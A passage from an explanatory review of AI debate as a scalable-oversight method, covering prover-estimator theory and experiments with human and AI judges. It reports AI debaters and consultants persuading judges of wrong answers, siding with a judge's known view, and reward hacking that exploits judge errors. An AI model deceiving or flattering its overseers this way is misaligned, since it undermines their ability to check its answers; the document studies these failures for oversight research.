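Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, took a different approach. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to find a flaw in Alice's argument. In their protocol, Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates. Alice is the *prover*, who argues for an answer, and Bob is the *estimator*, who says how likely her claims are to be true. A debate proceeds as follows:

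1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives his own probability for each possible answer, and Alice earns a small reward that rises with the probability he gives to hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how likely they are to be true or false together. His estimates imply a new probability for the original claim.
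4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses the difference between Bob's probability and this verdict.

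The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses. Suppose her claim is true but Bob gives it only a 20% chance, and she says this is too low. If his estimates for the subclaims imply 90%, he has contradicted himself and she gains 0.7 times that round's weight. If they still imply 20%, at least one of them must be too low, and she can challenge that one next. Bob can delay being caught, but he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge.

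Suppose that Alice's claim is false and that she splits it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Neither Alice nor Bob knows which one. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. His estimates are consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so comparing his estimates with that view doesn't help Alice.

She must now pick a subclaim and say whether 90% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low and the debate ends there, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed and still average zero. To keep Alice from profiting from a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob only needs to state honestly how uncertain they both are.

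Brown-Cohen and Irving's team proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, on average over many questions. The proof starts with estimates that give every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice has a way to tell the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove her advantage, until she has none left. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice.

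Nobody could build Bob this way in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, and getting those could take an exponential amount of computing. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him. Bob must also adapt to Alice's strategy, so the paper recommends updating him several times for each update to her. The guaranteed limit on his computing power includes a factor of 2³ᵐ, where *m* is the number of subclaims in each round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for the ten in the example.

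### What the stability assumption demands

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true argument. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and the main claim depends on all of them. Bob again gives each a 90% chance of being true and says exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. Alice has little to gain by exposing such a small error, so she may lose the debate even though she is right.

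To rule this out, the protocol requires an honest Alice to find a *stable* argument. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means that a small chance of error in the subclaims has only a small effect on the conclusion.

The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Alice claims that most studies support it. To overturn her claim, at least one sixth of all the studies would have to change from supporting the drug to not supporting it. If these are a random selection from the supporting studies, each supporting study has a (1/6)/(2/3), or 25%, chance of being among them. An error rate of 25% is therefore enough to change the conclusion with certainty, and ρ is 4.

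An argument that needs all of its *m* steps has a ρ of *m*, because one wrong step in a random place ruins it. A chain of 1,000 steps therefore has a ρ of 1,000. A majority can be fragile too. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake changes the result, so ρ is 50.

An honest Bob can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable, so the stability assumption is needed only for true ones. The protocol can therefore keep *b* low in all cases, but *a* may also be low for true claims that have no stable argument. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should teach her to use it.

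An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. That definition used probabilities that depended on other subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting changes in the overall probability of each subclaim.

Critics have answered that the protocol leaves most of the practical problem open. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting both, and the protocol does something similar when an argument is unstable. If the organizers set ρ high enough to allow a long chain of reasoning, the rewards for honesty become so small that training would need about as many debates as the chain has steps. The critics want a protocol that recognizes when the debaters can quickly find a mistake, even in a long, fragile argument.

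Brown-Cohen and colleagues largely accept the limitation. Their protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so they consider it safer to reject both. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on a long series of imprecise human judgments all being right. Mathematical proofs are fragile but precise, so the debaters could have a computer program check them and use the protocol for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether most important questions have stable arguments, which only experiments can show.

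### How little the judge needs to read

Judges may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of reaching the right verdict. In one of the paper's protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it, and the two earlier results it depends on.

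To settle a debate about a computation with *s* simple steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on every bit of a question a million bits long, the judge needs to read at least about 20 bits. The paper proves that, for essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

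But these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only 23 bits because Bob already knows which step to name. If he doesn't, the judge has to check steps at random again, and may need to check 900 out of 1,000. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Which arguments escape

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small mistakes, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, until the judge checks the last claim directly.

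Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, but in fact most do not. She must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she says are supportive, his chance of picking one she lied about is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 25%. He can do this without knowing which papers she is lying about, as long as he understands how her conclusion depends on them and so can choose the right probabilities for his pick.

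In general, Bob's chance of continuing with a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ in each round, so his chance of catching Alice after *d* rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, the argument has 99³, or 970,299, claims at its lowest level. But Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate, so 147 debates are enough to catch it with 90% probability. If each claim instead rests on ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10 and his guaranteed chance after three rounds is only 1/1,000, the same as if he checked one of the 1,000 final steps at random.

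The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It works for each question instead of only on average, and an honest debater's best strategy no longer depends on what the opponent does. Bob may still need many repetitions when ρ or the number of rounds is large, so the organizers have to decide how sensitive an argument to allow.

A robust argument can sometimes be checked without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, presents protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a checker. Li and colleagues explain that one version applies to computations that still give the right answer when a small fraction of the human judgments in them are wrong. The other needs those judgments to follow a special algebraic pattern. When an argument is robust, random checks can largely replace Bob's search for flaws, because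 a false conclusion requires many mistakes.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better than theirs if it treats human judgment as a black box. In such a protocol, Bob and the judge can ask what a person would say about a claim, but cannot use knowledge of how the person reaches that answer. If every way of splitting up a question has a sensitivity of at least ρ in each of *d* rounds, Bob and the judge need roughly ρᵈ of these answers to find a false claim reliably. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same black-box assumption. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers have built much stronger protocols by using the details of the program inside the box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this for human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment might help.

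## Experiments: people judging debates between AI systems

The theory of debate assumes that people can judge simple claims reliably. Since 2022, several research groups have tested how well people judge whole debates about questions whose answers the researchers know. Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy.

In these experiments, half of the persuasion in both debate and consultancy is for the true answer, so a rise in average accuracy shows a truth advantage, unless the judges started below 50% and could have improved by guessing. If *a* and *b* are measured in percentage points of judges who change their answers, consultancy raises accuracy by (*a* − *b*)/2, so a gain of 5 points means a truth advantage of 10.

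### Early debates about short stories

Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported the first results in two 2022 papers, which tested whether single-turn and two-turn debates help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, and the debaters were people rather than AI systems. Reading the debates did not make judges more accurate, so the studies found no advantage for truth.

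Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. When the debaters were people, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. When the debaters were AI systems, debate had no such advantage. The study shows that an opponent can improve judges' accuracy, but comparing debate with consultancy does not show how persuasive the true and false sides were separately.

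### AI debaters who have read the story

A year later, AI debaters did help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the information gap. They had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, debate questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, chose the most persuasive.

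Twenty-one people who had passed a training phase made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the main test. Khan and colleagues also used AI models as judges.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so debate brought judges who had read none of the story almost to that level. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods worked equally well. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, although they could ask about whatever they were most unsure of.

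The study shows both an accuracy gain and a truth advantage. But the judges were experienced by the end, and 47 questions about short stories are a narrow sample of what people argue about.

### What the information gap and the quotations contribute

The consultancy result suggests that much of the gain came from access to the story. A single AI that was wrong half the time raised people's accuracy by 18 points, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10. By the formula above, an 18-point gain means the single AI had a truth advantage of 36 points, probably because it quoted the story. A judge who knows nothing about a story can learn from almost any real passage, and real passages tend to support the right answer.

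The judges could also trust quotations marked as verified. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked the exact matches, and the researchers told judges to believe only those. This closely resembles the situation Milgrom and Roberts analyzed, in which interested parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a program, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out.

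They tested how much quotations matter, using an AI judge. Compared with debates where the debaters could both argue and quote, the judge was less accurate when they could only argue and more accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 369 people that the way a debater presents its case can move verdicts toward its side, whether that side is right or wrong.

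The information gap also makes the debaters' task unusually easy. Both debaters know the facts, they disagree about a short text, and a single sentence can often settle the disagreement. Obfuscated arguments are unlikely here. Khan and colleagues chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. They were unsure whether debate would work as well on questions that depend on much more evidence, such as a whole scientific literature, or when the debaters are better at reasoning than the judge and not just better informed.

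### Why more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts

Khan and colleagues tested whether judges do worse as debaters become more persuasive. They ran a tournament of 20 AI debaters, which they made by giving four language models different ways of improving their arguments. Some debaters wrote several versions and used the most persuasive, and others revised a draft after receiving criticism. An AI judge decided who won.

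The researchers rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which a debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended right answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. In further debates on new questions, each between copies of the same debater, the AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

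The same method of improving persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy, where the model has no opponent. Consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones, so the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments may then have let them try deceptive approaches.

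This is the study's most direct evidence of a truth advantage, but it covers a particular kind of persuasiveness. Ratings depended mostly on which language model a debater used, and stronger debaters gave more and longer verified quotations. A debater that becomes more persuasive by finding better evidence will benefit more when it is right, but one that gets better at flattering the judge may not. The tournament also used only AI judges, and its debaters were models that companies had trained in ways that tend to make them honest. Khan and colleagues did not know whether debate would work with deceptive models.

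### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject that divides people, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 skeptics.

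Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then spent about 11 minutes with either two debaters or one consultant and could ask questions. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference in final accuracy between the two was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). Judges started well above 50%, so random changes of mind would have made them less accurate. The debates therefore show a truth advantage as well as an accuracy gain.

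Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while skeptics were 4.7 points more accurate. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate over their starting accuracy. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate, while it made skeptics 5 points more accurate. The 4.7-point difference for skeptics was not statistically significant, and neither was the test of whether prior beliefs changed the advantage of debate (*p* = 0.13).

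In the paper, debate helped because the opponent protected judges who were already right from a misleading case. Of the judges who started with the right answer, 15% abandoned it after debate, compared with 31% after consultancy. The opponent did not help to correct mistakes. Of the judges who started with the wrong answer, 45% changed to the right one after debate, about the same as the 46% who did so after consultancy.

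The truth advantage can be calculated more exactly from the consultancy sessions, because the paper separates them by whether the consultant and the judge started out right.

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

When the consultant was right, the share of correct judges rose from 62% to 84%, so *a* is 22 points. When the consultant was wrong, the share fell from 61% to 37%, so *b* is about 23 points. The consultant therefore helped these judges when it was right about as much as it misled them when it was wrong, and the break-even share is about 52%.

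Yet among judges who disagreed with the consultant, a right consultant changed the minds of 75% and a wrong one changed the minds of only 51%. These facts are compatible because most judges started out right, so a wrong consultant had more people to win over. If half the judges had started out right and changed their minds at the same rates, *a* would have been 32 points and *b* only 16. The same tool can therefore look symmetric with an audience that already knows most of the answers and asymmetric with one that does not.

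The main weakness of the evidence is that all 896 sessions came from 68 people. Judgments by the same person tend to be alike, as do judgments about the same claim. The paper's tests of how often judges changed their answers treat every session as independent, which may make those results look more certain than they are.

### Debates without a hidden text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues removed the information gap by giving debaters no text hidden from the judge. The debaters, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also had no tool to verify quotations. They knew more than most of their judges only because the model had learned more in training. Each of the 507 participants judged one case, so the study avoids the problem of repeated judgments by the same person.

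The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a significant change after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.028). Accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy, but this change was not significant (*p* = 1.0).

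Because the debate group started below 50%, random guessing alone could have raised its accuracy. But random guessers should change right answers as often as wrong ones. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong changed their answer (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%). In the consultancy group, the rates were almost equal, at 41% of those who started out wrong and 44% of those who started out right. This suggests that debate gave the truth an advantage and consultancy did not.

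The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people), but neither change was significant after correction. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is smaller but more convincing, because accuracy started close to 50% and guessing therefore cannot explain the rise.

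The advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was 57.6% among the 92 people in the debate group and 48.75% among the 80 in the consultancy group, a difference that could easily arise by chance (a simple comparison gives *p* ≈ 0.24). The difference between the two groups' gains is larger, but partly because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower. The consultancy group was also too small to rule out a truth advantage of 20 points in consultancy.

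The choice of questions may have favored the truth. Carro and colleagues required each false debater to stay consistent with a false general claim, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In that debate, the honest side could point out that Concorde had carried passengers, while the other side had to insist that no such aircraft existed. A falsehood about a small detail would be much harder to expose. On the other hand, the participants agreed not to look anything up, which made invented facts harder to catch. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them.

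The single AI's truth advantage was 36 points in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but about −1 in Rahman and colleagues' and −5 in Carro and colleagues'. The most likely explanation is that only the first experiment combined a text the judges hadn't read with automatically verified quotations. Without both, people seem to have needed an opposing AI to tell a true case from a false one.

### Related questions and group votes

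If a debate changes how someone understands a subject, it should help them answer related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by having 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, a person might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier.

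Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. The second figure was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction; 95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to a related question, because people did about as well on it as others did on the question debated. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so the study does not show whether the benefit carries over or disappears.

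Voting produced the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the debate readers into 72 groups of three, matched by the debate they had read, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028).

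Much of this follows from the arithmetic of voting. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority will be right 0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 = 63% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right about 43% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' individual tendency to be right or wrong, so it helps only if they are already right more than half the time. After the debate, groups in which most members had begun with a false belief about the general topic were still wrong more often than right.

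After the debate, 127 people discussed their answers with one another. Their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

### Whether judges know when they are right

In two experiments, people judging debates were more accurate when they were more confident. Khan and colleagues' human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Carro and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern, with accuracy rising from 61.3% to 74.0% when they counted only answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Someone using debate to supervise an AI could accept the confident verdicts and investigate the others.

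Judges' confidence is less reliable after consultancy, where they hear a single AI, than after debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did, although accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, with the *Brier score*. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

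### AI judges

Replacing the human judges with AI models would be much cheaper. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's accuracy after debate was 69.8%, about the same as people's 70.1%. It was 78.5% when the researchers gave GPT-4o the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and also told the debaters about them. Every kind of AI judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The models may have learned many facts about COVID-19 in training, so these figures don't show how much they learned from the debates.

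Carro and colleagues asked AI judges for an answer before the debate as well as after it, and the results were mixed.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
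| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 shows a significant accuracy gain, and the small model Gemma-3-4B shows a large loss. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had more opportunities to mislead them than to inform them. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate does not consistently help AI judges who have the same information as the debaters.

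The order of the arguments also strongly affected the smallest models. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when the same argument came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Researchers can measure a truth advantage with such judges only if they present every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct mistaken AI judges by instructing some judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The results are hard to interpret because the researchers told these judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may simply have been following the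 first instruction.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debates in panels of three or seven, with a majority assigned either the true or the false general belief. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even though those who were right had reported greater confidence. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven.

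Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones in uniform panels. That would be a negative truth advantage, but the evidence is weak. In three-judge panels, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.22, allowing for the judges' confidence). Carro and colleagues also note that the model may have complied more with the instruction to hold a false belief than with the instruction to hold a true one.

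The evidence that the judges conformed to the majority is stronger. When uniform three-judge panels had to agree on an answer, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022).

Panels of different models did better. Minority judges in these panels corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones (27.8% versus 11.1% in panels of seven). Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006). The judges also had different assigned personalities and backgrounds, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the benefit came from those or from using different models.

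## Experiments: AI judges and AI debaters trained to win

People cannot check every answer an AI system gives during training, so a company that trained its systems through debate would need AI judges for most debates. It would also have to reward the debaters for winning. Either change could remove the advantage that truth had with human judges, because AI judges may make mistakes that people would not, and training may teach debaters to exploit those mistakes.

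### Weak judges and strong debaters

An early test with AI judges, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read. Five others tested subjects such as arithmetic, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one included images. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, all of them now far behind the best systems.

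Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of question. But debate often did no better than letting the judge answer alone:

| Judge | Debate vs. answering alone, article hidden | Debate vs. answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
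| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The researchers considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges when nothing was hidden, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. Even on the questions with a hidden article, judges did best when the researchers let them read the article.

In a separate tournament, all five debaters were still more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, but here it grew slightly at best, and showed no clear trend on questions where nothing was hidden.

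The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge itself made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

### When the AI chooses its own side

The researchers also looked at the cases in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answer it would have given on its own, as a chatbot normally does. That answer was right for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

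Judges agreed with a lone consultant about as often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also a few more of its right ones. Whether adding an opponent is worthwhile depends on *q*, the share of answers that are right.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a lone consultant's answers, whether right or wrong, and that adding an opponent reduces this to 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the opponent raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to 65%. If the AI is right 88% of the time, the opponent lowers it from 80% to 76%. The judge is equally accurate with or without the opponent when the AI is right 80% of the time. In the real experiment, when the AI had chosen its side, judges answering questions about a hidden article were more accurate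 with a lone consultant than with a debate.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. One AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither debater had to defend a view it thought was wrong.

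Each judge's score was its *macro-F1*, the average of its scores for recognizing right solutions and for recognizing wrong ones. The score for wrong solutions is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's rejections that were correct and *R* is the share of wrong solutions that it rejected. The score for right solutions works the same way. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are right.

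| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking after consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

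The first three gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. The third gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions. The last two columns cover only correct verdicts.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about equally good, so the judge had nothing to gain from it. Those two judges also tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it. The need for a critic more accurate than the judge fits the results in the previous section, where most of the AI judges could already answer the questions without help.

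Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of judge capability.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's opinion, which was safe because the critic could agree with a right answer and wasn't trained to win.

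### Arguing for what the model believes

A debater may argue better for a true answer because it is true, or only because the debater believes it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of belief alone by using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models 300 questions several times in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

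All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had already favored. This would produce a truth advantage only on subjects where the models' beliefs are mostly true. Suppose a model is *d* points more persuasive for the side it believes, and its beliefs are right on a share *r* of questions. If truth itself makes no further difference, its average truth advantage is:

*rd* − (1 − *r*)*d* = *d*(2*r* − 1)

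With *d* = 10, the truth advantage is 8 points if the model is right on 90% of questions, zero if it is right on half, and −4 points if it is right on 30%. The same model could favor truth in arithmetic and falsehood on a subject where it has learned a popular mistake.

Belief may not have made the arguments better. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what their author believed, it rated those against the author's view as clearer and more relevant. The judge may instead have shared the debaters' opinions. On average, about 85% of its verdicts on a given question went to the same side, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

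The debaters did not always argue for what they believed either. When Carro and colleagues let them choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with them, they often chose the judge's side. They rarely chose the side they disbelieved when they knew nothing about the judge.

### Reward hacking

*Reinforcement learning* trains an AI model by trial and error. The model writes many answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When no program can check the answers, another AI model can judge and score them. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

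The model is then rewarded for convincing the judge, whether or not its answer is right. *Reward hacking* is when the model learns to raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Training against a judge can therefore raise *q* by teaching the model to find the right answer more often, while also raising *b* by teaching it to make wrong answers convincing.

### Training debaters on short stories

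*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training debaters to win can make verdicts more accurate. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts. They separately trained the small model as a lone consultant.

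Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultancy training raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The consultant argued for the right answer exactly half the time, so these figures show how the added persuasiveness was divided between right and wrong answers. If accuracy was at its average of 68% both before and after training, the judge's agreement with the consultant must have risen from 54% to 68% when the consultant was right, and from 18% to 32% when it was wrong. Both increases are 14 points, so training made the consultant more persuasive by the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

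Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. Trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more, although the drop in quoting was barely significant. What the debaters learned also worked on a second judge, GPT-4o, but much of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they had trained with.

The researchers then compared several ways of presenting the arguments:

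| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one assigned answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both cases side by side, written independently | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Giving the judge a case for each side accounted for seven of the nine points by which debate beat consultancy in judge accuracy. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, because judges were just as accurate after single-round debates, in which nobody could reply. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A tool could therefore provide much of the benefit of debate by showing people the best case for each answer.

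### Training debaters on mathematics

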